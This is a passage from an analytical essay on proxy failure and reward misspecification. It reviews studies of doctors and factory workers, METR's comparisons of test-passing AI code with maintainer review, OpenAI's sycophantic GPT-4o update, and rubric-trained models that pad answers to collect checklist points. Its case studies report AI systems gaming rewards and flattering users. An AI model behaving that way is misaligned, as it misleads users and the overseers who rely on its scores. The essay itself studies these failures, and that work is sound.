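In the first year, 22 of the 23 rewarded activities improved significantly faster than before. Progress then levelled off, and by the third year 14 of them were still above their projected levels. The researchers found no overall effect on the unrewarded activities in the first year. By the third year these had fallen significantly below their projected levels, though the researchers described the harm as small.

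This looks like mild competition for doctors' time and attention. Care improved over the whole period even for unrewarded activities, so patients did not end up worse off than at the start, but they lost some of the further improvement that the earlier trend suggested. That loss is uncertain because a three-year trend is a weak basis for a forecast, and improvement tends to slow as an activity approaches the point where every patient receives it. The scheme covered the whole country, so there were no similar English practices outside it for comparison.

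Because of this delay, a short trial can miss the damage. A health service that had checked the unrewarded activities after twelve months would have found no overall damage and might have concluded that rewarded and unrewarded care didn't compete.

The second study tested the trade-off between quantity and quality directly. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, first released in 2013, Fuhai Hong, Tanjim Hossain, John List and Migiwa Tanaka offered workers in Chinese factories a bonus for the quantity they produced and also recorded its quality. They collected more than 2,200 observations on 126 workers. Some workers normally received a flat wage, and others a piece rate, meaning a payment for each item.

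Workers on a flat wage produced much more under the bonus, and the quality of their work dropped sharply. Workers on a piece rate produced only slightly more, and the researchers found no effect on quality.

The flat-wage result resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor, except that quality fell rather than disappeared. Piece-rate workers already had a reason to work fast before the experiment, so the bonus changed their incentives less, and they may already have sacrificed quality. Their result therefore doesn't show that quantity and quality were compatible for them. A test for competition is most informative when the proxy is new to the participants, or when the test pushes them to optimise it much harder than they have in the past.

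### Questions for a new case

These models and studies suggest some questions to ask before optimising a subset proxy:

- What could someone do to raise the number if they cared about nothing else, and what would each of those actions do to the omitted features? A department could ask this about its publication count by listing the ways to produce another paper, including the embarrassing ones.
- Would neglecting an omitted feature free time, money or attention that could raise the number? If the same people do both kinds of work in the same hours, it probably would. If a separate team looks after the omitted feature with its own budget, it may not.
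- Do the features go together because of how the actions work, or because of how people happen to behave? A correlation in past data can't settle this if nobody in the data was trying hard to raise the number.
- How much of the omitted feature does each gain in the measured one displace, and how much does that loss matter? A department that loses half a good idea for every extra paper needs to know what an idea is worth compared with a paper.
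- Will the optimiser find methods that nobody uses now? A school's staff may know three ways to raise test scores, but a more capable optimiser has more options, so evidence from weaker ones may not carry over.
- Could someone assess the omitted features in a small sample, starting before the proxy becomes a target and continuing for several years? Reading twenty papers closely each year costs far less than judging every paper, and it could reveal a slow decline that the publication count would hide.

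## Looking for the pattern in trained AI systems

The studies of doctors and factory workers tracked both rewarded and unrewarded work. Researchers can make the same comparison in AI systems, and in some ways a better one, because they can inspect the reward function, train several copies of one system and stop training at any point.

To find out whether optimising a subset proxy lowers the omitted features, they need to do three things:

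- Establish which features the reward depends on and which it leaves out.
- Measure the omitted features separately, with something that played no part in the training.
- Compare those measurements before and after optimisation, or under weaker and stronger optimisation of the same reward.

If nobody knows what the reward covers, a bad result may come from measuring an included feature badly rather than from leaving one out. A check that resembles the reward will probably miss the same things. Without a comparison, a feature that looks neglected may have been just as low before optimisation. These studies can reveal an actual proxy loss, but rarely the ideal loss, because nobody knows the best attainable result.

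Two well-known papers from 2022 compared weaker with stronger optimisation, though not always on subset proxies. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt trained systems of differing capability on faulty rewards in simulated environments. The more capable systems often scored higher on the faulty reward and lower on the true one. At least one faulty reward, the pandemic reward that Laidlaw and colleagues later used, was a subset proxy because it left out political costs. Others included the right features but gave them the wrong weights.

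In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained a model to imitate another model's scores, which they treated as the true scores, and then optimised for the imitation's scores. This proxy was inaccurate, but it didn't leave out any particular feature by design, so it isn't clearly a subset proxy. As they optimised harder, the true score rose and then fell. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same rise and fall for rewards based on written checklists, when the trained system is tested on questions unlike those in its training.

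### Code that passes its tests

Automated tests of software are a fairly clear subset proxy. They check what a program does, but not whether it has documentation or whether another programmer could understand it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with a fuller review in its *Research Update* (2025). An agent built on the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, and 38 per cent of its attempts passed the tests that the projects' own programmers had written. Reviewers read 15 of its submissions and judged that none was good enough to add to the project without changes.

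Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting or similar faults. The reviewers estimated that fixing each of the four would take 26 minutes on average, while the original programmers had needed about 1.3 hours for a whole task.

The same faults were about as common among the 11 submissions that failed the tests. If passing the tests had drawn effort away from documentation, we would expect the submissions that passed to have worse documentation, and there is no sign of that. But four submissions are far too few to rule out such an effect, and the agent never saw the tests, so it wasn't optimising for them directly.

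METR (2026) repeated the comparison with four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software problems. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers didn't know which changes were AI-written, and they approved only 68 per cent of the human-written ones. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Some were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, and others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem.

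The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, which allows a rough comparison over time. The maintainers' approval rate rose about 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the rate of passing the tests. METR treats this as weak evidence because the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when only models that led the field at their release are included.

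Even if the difference is real, approval rose. The move from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved the quality of the code, which the tests don't measure. The developers may also have trained for quality, or quality may come with general ability, and outsiders can't tell which without knowing the rewards used in training. So the comparisons show that tests omit features that matter to maintainers, but not that optimising for tests makes those features worse. The agents also had only one attempt and no feedback, and METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the faults.

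### A thumbs-up as a reward

Companies seldom describe the rewards they use, but OpenAI disclosed part of one after an update to ChatGPT went wrong. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released a version of its GPT-4o model that was noticeably sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

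According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each response. These record whether someone likes an answer when they read it. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. For example, someone might approve of an answer that encourages them to resign tomorrow, then regret resigning a month later (own example).

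The new reward was added to the existing ones. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Adding a reward can have this effect even if the weight on the main signal stays the same. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point less than an honest one on the main signal and 2 points more on user feedback. The flattering answer gets the higher total reward once the weight on feedback exceeds half the weight on the main signal (own example). Near that threshold, a small increase in the feedback weight could therefore change the model's behaviour a lot.

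This diagnosis is plausible but rests on little measurement. OpenAI didn't test for sycophancy in its release process, so there are no figures from before and after the update. It also changed several things at once, including using fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of users, and it suspects that each change may have contributed.

The case is better evidence of how a company can miss the problem. Before release, OpenAI tested the new model with a small number of users and looked at measures that included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. Since the reward used the same kind of feedback, a model that had learned to please people would do well in both training and the trial. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in the trial seemed to like it.

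### Twitter's engagement ranking

Researchers outside a company can still compare what its algorithm selects with what people would otherwise have seen. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this for Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). Twitter's ranking relied on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. Twitter had found in its own experiments that this ranking made people spend more time on the site than a chronological feed did, so the algorithm was increasing something close to its target.

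In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 users and collected two sets of tweets for each. One set contained the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown, and the other the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about every tweet, in a random order. Like the stylised recommendation service, the comparison starts from a neutral ordering, but here people reported on the omitted features.

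The table gives the average effect of the engagement ranking compared with the chronological feed. Effects are in standard deviations, which measure how much answers varied from tweet to tweet in the chronological feed.

| What users reported | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
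| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political topics only | −0.18 |

Several omitted features got worse, especially readers' anger and their opinion of the other political side. But readers also felt happier, and they wanted to see the selected tweets slightly more than the chronological ones. Whether the ranking did harm overall depends on how much each of these features matters, and we can't determine that from the survey. Judged by users' stated preferences, the ranking did a little good across all topics and some harm on political ones.

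Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same twenty or so tweets by choosing the ten that each user most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement ranking. However, it was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side. It also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. Stated preferences are therefore also a proxy that leaves things out, such as contact with people who disagree. The researchers reduced this problem by favouring the less hostile tweet when a user valued two equally.

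This study meets the standard quite well for a deployed system. Its main weakness is covering only one strength of optimisation at one moment, so we can't tell whether the omitted features would keep getting worse as the ranking improved. The algorithm also has some influence on the chronological feed, because the ranking affects which accounts people follow and what others post. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Their reactions to single tweets may also fade. Milli and colleagues cite experiments of up to three months on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on political polarisation.

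### Training on a checklist

Some recent experiments control the optimisation directly. They use language models trained to give answers that satisfy a checklist, or rubric. No automatic test can establish whether medical advice is good, so a second language model acts as the judge and decides which items on the checklist an answer satisfies. If every item describes something desirable, the usual reward is

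reward = (w₁s₁ + … + wₘsₘ) ÷ (w₁ + … + wₘ),

where wᵢ is the weight of item i, and sᵢ is 1 if the answer satisfies that item and 0 if it doesn't.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medical checklists. They scored its answers to HealthBench, a set of medical questions, in two ways. Coverage measures how well an answer meets detailed criteria specific to each question, which resemble the items that training rewarded. Appropriateness measures whether the answer gets the decision right for the particular person, using separate criteria written by practising clinicians. Training never used the clinicians' criteria, and different models supplied the reward and judged the final answers.

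Averaged over three training runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. After training, the model wrote four times as much. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" was more than 10,000 characters long and failed both of the clinicians' criteria for that case. One criterion required that the answer not bury the advice to seek care in a mass of text.

When the researchers trained the model again and tested it along the way, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 training steps and ended at 23.8. More than 60 per cent of the total fall had happened by step 50 (own arithmetic). Stopping at 95 per cent of the highest proxy value gave a good result in the stylised recommendation service, but here anyone who waited for the proxy score to level off might well have stopped too late.

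The researchers also found a way to predict the problem before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without any analysis raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, and adding a needless high-risk test made almost no difference. If the effects add up, an answer could lose its most important recommendation, name a relevant item without analysing it, and still score 6.4 points higher (own arithmetic). The theorem on omitted features centres on this kind of exchange, except that here the important advice was often on the checklist but was given too little weight.

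### Separating bad marking from missing items

A score on independent criteria can fall because the checklist omits something, or because the judge gives credit for items that the answers don't satisfy. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated these explanations by training a language model with either a weak judge or a strong one. Three leading models from different companies then marked the answers again.

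The weak judge's bad marking was a large part of the problem. In the medical training run, the three models unanimously rejected 39 per cent of newly credited items early on and 65 per cent by the end. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

The answers got worse in other ways even with better marking. When the three models compared medical answers using the checklist, they preferred the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8 per cent of questions. Without the checklist, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent.

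| Quality | Change after training with the strong judge |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

To see what the reward covered, Mahmoud and colleagues sorted nearly 13,000 checklist items by type. About 90 per cent of the weight went to items that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9 per cent went to items that check whether a claim is true or penalise something undesirable. It is easy to list facts that belong in an answer, but nobody can list every way an answer might mislead or ramble. During training, the share of items of the first type that answers satisfied rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share for the second type fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent.

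This experiment fits the standard better than any of the others, because it examines the contents of the reward, rates the neglected qualities separately and compares the same model before and after training. However, the researchers had the resources for only one training run per setting, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs. Language models also supplied every rating of overall quality. The three judges' ratings agreed on the direction of each change, but all three may rate long answers lower than doctors or patients would.

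*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) describes a similar decline in a model trained for general conversation. The checklist score kept rising, while the model's success rate on a separate benchmark improved at first and then fell. The researchers traced part of this to answers that listed irrelevant or repetitive content to satisfy more checklist items, without regard for readability or conciseness.

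### How much of the decline comes from omission

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the remaining decline to what the checklists leave out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of it to adding up the item scores. A correct decision to call an ambulance can earn as many points as a reminder to drink water, so a model can make up for missing the decision by collecting easier points. The researchers tested this by changing only how they combined the items.

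| Version of the medical model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of items | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the maximum answer length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same items in groups, with credit only for complete groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same items, with one overall judgement of the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Groups rewritten by a language model, with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

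Grouping the items recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness without adding any new feature to the reward, so omission alone can't explain that part of the loss. It is more like the failure of a proxy such as x + y, which includes both features but combines them too simply.

Each failure clause in the last row describes a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels a whole group's credit. Removing these clauses lowered appropriateness by only 2.3 points, which is within the variation between training runs. Even the best version in the table remains about 17 points below the untrained model. The researchers think this is because the reward still adds up the groups, so extra material still increases it. The lack of a penalty for unrequested material would explain the gap equally well, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

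Halving the maximum length didn't help much either. Answers became 42 per cent shorter, but their appropriateness was almost unchanged. This makes sense if items compete for space, because a tighter limit doesn't make the model any more likely to use the space for the right advice.

But appropriateness and coverage could have risen together from where the untrained model began. The researchers also trained a copy of the model to imitate example answers from the same dataset, without using the checklist as a reward. It scored 66.3 on appropriateness, compared with 26.0 for the model trained on the weighted sum, and 35.1 on coverage, against 31.9 in the main comparison. Optimising the checklist therefore produced a model that was worse on both, much like the wasteful path in the two-feature example, which gives up beauty before the budget requires it.

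### Where quality improved

The same training improved writing. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives the change in appropriateness for four subjects, averaged over three runs. The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers in each subject to test how the reward responded to extra material that was correct and relevant but no checklist item required.

| Subject | Change in appropriateness | Reward for unrequested material |
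|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +18.9 |

Extra material raised the reward in every subject, so this incentive alone doesn't predict where quality will fall. Empty mentions of checklist items raised the reward substantially in medicine, less in dialogue, and not detectably in science or writing. This helps to explain why medicine did worst, but not why writing improved. One possible explanation is that the model worked the extra material into its stories and essays instead of adding it at the end, but the researchers consider the question open.

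The improvement in writing is a problem for broader claims about reward hacking. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that every reward compresses complex human aims into a simpler score, and that optimising such a score inevitably leads to reward hacking. Subset proxies are one kind of compression. The writing checklists surely left out much of what makes prose good, yet 300 steps of optimising them did no harm that the researchers could detect. Longer training might have made the writing worse, as the long-run theorems would suggest if the omitted qualities compete with the measured ones.

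These results also depend on the judge. When two models compared science answers without a checklist, one chose the untrained model's answer in 1.2 per cent of pairs and the other chose it in 90.3 per cent. Their choices agreed much more closely for medicine and writing. So for science, even the direction of the change is uncertain until people who know the subject read the answers.

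## Choosing which features to measure

The medical checklists went wrong partly because they left out features. Measuring more features is the obvious remedy, but it takes money and effort, and some features are worth far more than others.

### What one more feature is worth

In the recommendation example, four features count equally and their squares may add up to at most 100. If the service maximises the sum of k of these features, each measured feature ends at 10/√k and the rest at zero, so true utility is k × 10/√k, or 10√k (own calculations).

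| Features measured | True utility at the end | Gain from the last one added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | |
| 2 | 14.14 | 4.14 |
| 3 | 17.32 | 3.18 |
| 4 | 20 | 2.68 |

A service that measures only revenue and engagement quality should therefore start measuring diversity if that costs less than 3.18 units of true utility.

Neth's rule compares the cost of using true utility with the ideal proxy loss, so it considers only two options, measuring every feature or keeping the proxy as it is. The options in between are also worth checking. For a proxy with two features, the ideal loss is 5.86. If measuring diversity and measuring well-being cost 3 units each, adding both costs 6, so under the rule the service should keep the proxy. But adding diversity alone leaves 17.32 − 3 = 14.32, slightly more than the 14.14 the service gets now (own calculation).

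The gain of 3.18 also applies only if the service will maximise some proxy anyway. If it starts at (2, 3, 5, 6), where true utility is 16, it could instead leave the ranking alone. Compared with that, maximising three features gains only 1.32. If measuring diversity reduces utility by 2, a proxy that includes it is still better than the old one, but leaving the ranking alone is better than both (own calculation).

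Measurement may also draw on the same budget as the features. For example, a survey that asks users about diversity takes some of their attention. With three features and m of the 100 units spent on measurement, true utility ends at √(3 × (100 − m)), which is above 14.14 if m is less than a third of the budget (own calculation).

The features in this example matter equally, so it doesn't show the most important consideration, which is how much each feature matters. Suppose community well-being counts three times as much as each of the others. Adding diversity to the two-feature proxy still raises true utility from 14.14 to 17.32, but adding well-being with its correct weight raises it to 33.17. Even if the designers wrongly gave well-being a weight of 1, true utility would reach 28.87 (own calculations). Adding the most important feature with a rough weight can therefore raise true utility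 much more than adding a convenient feature with an exact weight.

If true utility is a sum of separate terms, adding a feature to the proxy with its correct weight never makes the end state worse. The optimiser can still reach the state that the old proxy led to, and the features still left out end at their lower bounds either way (own derivation). This is not guaranteed if the weight is wrong.

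### When an omission is harmless

In the recommendation example, leaving out any feature does some harm because the optimiser can choose any mixture of features within the budget. When the optimiser has fewer options, a subset proxy can rank them without serious mistakes.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues give an example with a cleaning robot in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). A house has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room equally. The robot chooses which rooms to clean, so it has eight options. The table compares each option's true utility with its value under two subset proxies, one that counts only the attic and another that counts the attic and the bedroom.

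| Rooms cleaned | True utility | Attic only | Attic and bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| All three | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The attic-only proxy ranks one pair of outcomes in the wrong order. It ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. This mistake matters if the robot can't clean every room. If the attic takes as long to clean as the other two rooms together, and the battery lasts only that long, a robot that maximises this proxy cleans one room when it could have cleaned two (own example).

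The two-room proxy never ranks an option above one with higher true utility, because options that score 0 on the proxy have a true utility of at most 1, those that score 1 have 1 or 2, and those that score 2 have at least 2.

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if there are two options a and b such that

true utility of a < true utility of b, and proxy value of a > proxy value of b.

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, but this is a weaker guarantee than it may sound. A robot that maximises the two-room proxy can leave the kitchen dirty and so fall one room short of the ideal. The definition also ignores changes that leave the proxy score the same. If a robot switches from cleaning the attic and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, its two-room score stays the same while true utility falls from 2 to 1.

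As a rough rule, Skalse and colleagues suggest that leaving things out is safe if everything omitted matters less in total than any single thing included. This is very demanding. In a house with a hundred equally valuable rooms, covering 98 per cent of what matters isn't enough for this kind of safety. A proxy can safely omit one room but not two, because cleaning both omitted rooms is better than cleaning one measured room (own derivation).

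### How chance removes the guarantee

Even the two-room proxy fails if the robot can choose at random. For example, the robot could either clean the kitchen or toss a coin and clean the bedroom only if it lands heads. Cleaning the kitchen has a true utility of 1 and a proxy value of 0. The coin toss has an expected true utility of 0.5 and an expected proxy value of 0.5, so the proxy ranks it higher although it is worse (own example). The same problem would arise without a coin if the robot could clean half the bedroom.

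Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general for agents that follow a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. If an agent can use any stochastic policy, meaning one that may involve chance, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as true utility does, or if one of the two functions gives every policy the same value. A proxy that usefully simplifies true utility must therefore rank some pair of policies in the opposite order from true utility.

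The argument is short if the agent can toss a biased coin at the start and remember the result. If a proxy is unhackable, some policy is best by both measures and some policy is worst by both. The agent can use the coin to mix these two policies in any proportion. Every other policy matches one such mixture in true utility and one in proxy value. These must be the same mixture, because otherwise any mixture between them would be better than the policy by one measure and worse by the other, which would make the proxy hackable.

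Cleaning only the kitchen is an example. By both measures, cleaning all three rooms is best and cleaning none is worst. Cleaning only the kitchen has a third of the highest true utility and a proxy value of 0. A 1/3 chance of cleaning everything, and otherwise nothing, therefore matches its true utility, while a chance of 0 matches its proxy value. A chance halfway between these, 1/6, gives a true utility of 0.5, below the kitchen's 1, and a proxy value of 0.33, above the kitchen's 0 (own calculation). Skalse and colleagues give a longer proof for agents that can't remember an initial coin toss.

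Considering only policies that come close to maximising the proxy doesn't ensure that there is an unhackable proxy that differs from true utility, and neither does allowing only a little randomness. But if the policies come from a finite list, and at least two of them lead to different behaviour, there is always some unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to true utility. This result doesn't imply that the proxy is easier to measure than true utility.

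The definition is arguably too strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, because it counts a reversal even if no optimiser would ever encounter it. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover how to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing score would undervalue that discovery. They suggest ignoring reversals that lose little true utility, or weighting each reversal by how likely the optimiser is to encounter it. I think the strict test is still useful when someone has a short, fixed list of options. But when an optimiser can invent new options, nearly every subset proxy fails the test, so the test can't help anyone choose between proxies.

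### Why measuring everything isn't enough

Someone who measures every feature still has to decide how much each one counts, and poor weights can lower true utility more than leaving features out. In the recommendation example, a proxy that gives revenue a weight of 100 and the other three features a weight of 1 leads to a state where revenue is almost 10, each of the others is about 0.1, and true utility is about 10.3. An equal-weight proxy that omits diversity and well-being reaches a true utility of 14.14 (own calculation).

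A much smaller weighting error can do as much harm as omitting a feature. If one weight is three times too high, true utility ends at 17.32, the same as if the proxy left out one feature. If one weight is about 6.5 times too high, the result is as bad as leaving out two. But if no weight is more than twice any other, true utility is at least 18.9 (own calculations). For this service, rough weights on all four features are therefore better than perfect weights on three, as long as the rough weights aren't off by a factor of three.

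Cross and colleagues work out how bad a complete proxy can be. They study proxies that strictly increase in every feature and call them tradeoff proxies, because such a proxy can differ from true utility only in how it trades one feature against another. Their theorem uses the Pareto frontier, which is the set of feasible states where no feature can rise unless another falls. If the feasible states are bounded, then for any level η below the best attainable true utility:

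some tradeoff proxy leads to a true utility of η or less ⇔ some state on the frontier has a true utility of η or less.

The easy half of the proof shows that optimising a tradeoff proxy always ends on the frontier. From any state off the frontier, some feature could increase without any other decreasing, which would raise the proxy. True utility can therefore end at η or below only if some state on the frontier has true utility that low.

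For the other half, we need to show that for any state t on the frontier, some proxy is highest at t. We can score every state by its largest shortfall from t, so that a state scores −2 if its worst feature is 2 units below that feature's value in t. Then t itself scores zero. Every other feasible state has at least one feature below its value in t, since otherwise t wouldn't be on the frontier, so every other state scores less than zero. This score doesn't quite qualify as a tradeoff proxy, because raising a feature that isn't the worst one leaves the score unchanged. Cross and colleagues give a construction that fixes this.

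In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, every feasible state that uses the whole budget is on the frontier, including the states that subset proxies lead to. So if the feasible states are closed and bounded, then for every subset proxy there is a complete proxy that leads to the same state (own derivation), which means that measuring every feature gives no protection in the worst case.

The shape of the frontier determines how much a given error matters. Cross and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an AI agent that buys ingredients for a restaurant and prepares the meals. The agent has accurate data on both features in its objective: the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With cheaper ingredients, it can serve more meals, but customers are less satisfied. At one point on the frontier, it serves the most meals and customers have no satisfaction, so some proxy that rewards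 both features is highest there.

Suppose meals and satisfaction can add up to at most 10, and true utility is the square root of meals plus the square root of satisfaction. An even split is best and gives 4.47. Maximising a proxy of 1.1 × meals + satisfaction gives 10 meals and no satisfaction, where true utility is 3.16. The weight on meals is only 10 per cent too high, but along a straight frontier each extra meal removes one unit of satisfaction, so the proxy keeps rising until no satisfaction is left. On the curved frontier of the recommendation example, the same error in one weight lowers true utility only from 20 to 19.98 (own calculations).

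Cross and colleagues show why comparing a proxy with people's own judgements in a sample of situations may not reveal bad weights, even when agreement is high. In their example, a railway junction has two trains and two switches, with four possible settings. People value these at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last is a crash. An agent could match people's values for the first three but value the crash at 1. It would then agree with people on three of the four settings and still cause the crash. With ten switches there are 1,024 settings, and disagreement on just one could do the same damage (own arithmetic).

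As Cross and colleagues acknowledge, these results show that harmful proxies exist, but they don't show that anyone is likely to end up with one. Estimating that likelihood would require assigning probabilities to different proxies. Cross and colleagues consider treating simpler proxies as more likely, but a function's simplicity depends on the programming language used to describe it, and by choosing the language, one can make any given function look as likely or unlikely as one wants.

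A complete proxy has one clear advantage when features don't compete. The head teacher who cares only about test scores has no reason to close the volunteers' garden, but she also has no reason to replace the volunteers if they leave. If her proxy gave the garden any positive weight, she would have a reason to look after it.

### Using several proxies at once

People can use several proxies and require good results on all of them, instead of trying to find the right weights. Neth notes that machine-learning researchers use this technique, and he thinks that several indicators may in some cases guide economic policy better than gross domestic product alone.

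Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, develop the idea into a theory for AI systems. Each of their proxies is a specific requirement with three parts: a way to score errors, a set of situations in which to score them, and the highest acceptable average error. The aim is to violate as few requirements as possible. Once a system meets a requirement, reducing its error further doesn't count, so success on one requirement can't make up for failure on another.

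One example is a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. Most driving is routine, so a model can improve its average imitation score by predicting slightly better where people position themselves on a wide road, even if it gets worse at avoiding rare hazards. A separate requirement that covers only hazards prevents gains in routine driving from making up for worse hazard avoidance. It also lets the designers choose how much weight to give hazards, however rare those hazards are on real roads.

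Suppose the service in the recommendation example also had thresholds to meet, and had to raise revenue and engagement quality to at least 4 each, starting from (2, 3, 5, 6). It could do so without changing diversity or well-being, because the squares would add up to 93, which is within the budget of 100. True utility would rise from 16 to 19. But the state (4, 4, 0, 0) also meets both thresholds, and its true utility is only 8. Like the cap on happiness in the two-feature example, the thresholds remove the pressure on the omitted features but don't protect them. If all four features had to reach 4, true utility would be at least 16. A threshold of 6 for all four would be impossible to meet, because the squares would add up to at least 144 (own calculations).

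Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also propose that designers hold back some requirements during training and then test whether the system meets them anyway. Suppose the designers want to reject any system that misses more than 5 per cent of requirements by more than 0.1, on an error scale from 0 to 1. They can draw 120 new requirements at random, try the system on 35 situations for each, and accept it only if it passes every one. By one of the paper's theorems, a system that falls short of the standard then has at most a 5 per cent chance of being accepted (own calculation from the paper's formula).

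That test is practical to run and would catch a system that had learned to satisfy only the specific requirements it was trained on. However, the guarantee covers only the pool of requirements the designers draw from. If no requirement in the pool concerns community well-being, a service could pass all 120 while well-being collapsed. Even including a feature may not be enough. If requirements about diversity make up 3 per cent of the pool, a service that fails every one of them can still meet the 5 per cent standard (own example).

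Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua treat the choice of a pool of requirements as an open problem. They point out that many nearly identical requirements may leave an important aspect of the task uncovered. An AI system could help by proposing requirements and looking for missing ones, but it might overlook the same things as the system being tested. They also don't know how many requirements a system must train on before it can meet new ones too. Their training method is guaranteed to work only for the requirements used in training, and only if some system can meet them all by some margin.

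Neth makes the more basic objection that even a set of proxies can miss features nobody can measure. This is less serious if the missing feature has measurable effects. Nobody can measure community well-being directly, but people who feel unsafe may post less, report more abuse or leave. It would be harder for an optimiser to neglect well-being if it had to do well on all of these indicators instead of just one. Adding indicators helps much less if the same trick improves them all. For example, researchers who split their work into many small papers and cite each other's would raise their publication counts, their citation counts and any index that combines the two (own examples).

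### A dilemma for decision theory

Neth thinks the difficulty of choosing features is a problem for decision theory. According to decision theory, people should maximise a utility function, or its expected value if they are uncertain, but the theory doesn't specify which function to use. A broad utility function responds to many features and could plausibly capture what someone values, but nobody can write it down and calculate with it. A narrow one, such as the amount of money someone has, is easy to write down but leads to proxy failure. Neth asks how anyone can apply decision theory if neither kind of function is suitable.

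Neth compares this to a 1940s dispute about inductive logic, the attempt to find formal rules for learning from evidence. The philosopher Nelson Goodman objected that such rules give sensible results only for some ways of describing the world. They work for "green" but go wrong for "grue", an invented word for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. Rudolf Carnap, who had developed one of these formal systems, agreed that people would need a further theory of how to apply it. Neth thinks decision theory needs a similar theory for choosing a utility function.

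One reply is that nobody has to choose a utility function, because people can start from their preferences. Decision theory requires these to satisfy certain axioms. For example, someone who prefers a to b and b to c should also prefer a to c. Mathematicians have proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy all the axioms chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. On this view, people who obey the axioms will maximise their true utility without having to write it down.

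Neth answers that this gives "extremely thin normative guidance", because the axioms allow any utility function. A head of department who always prefers more papers to fewer has consistent preferences, and so does an AI system whose aims lead it to kill everyone. Requiring the AI system to learn people's preferences as well doesn't avoid the difficulty. Under suitable assumptions, the same theorems make learning someone's preferences equivalent to learning their utility function, so it is no easier than constructing a good proxy.

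I find this convincing for goals that people set for machines or institutions. The reply is stronger for a person who makes her own choices. A doctor comparing two treatments may take into account many things she could never list, and the axioms can help her notice when her judgements conflict. But she is then relying mostly on her own judgement, which an optimiser that has only a formula can't use.

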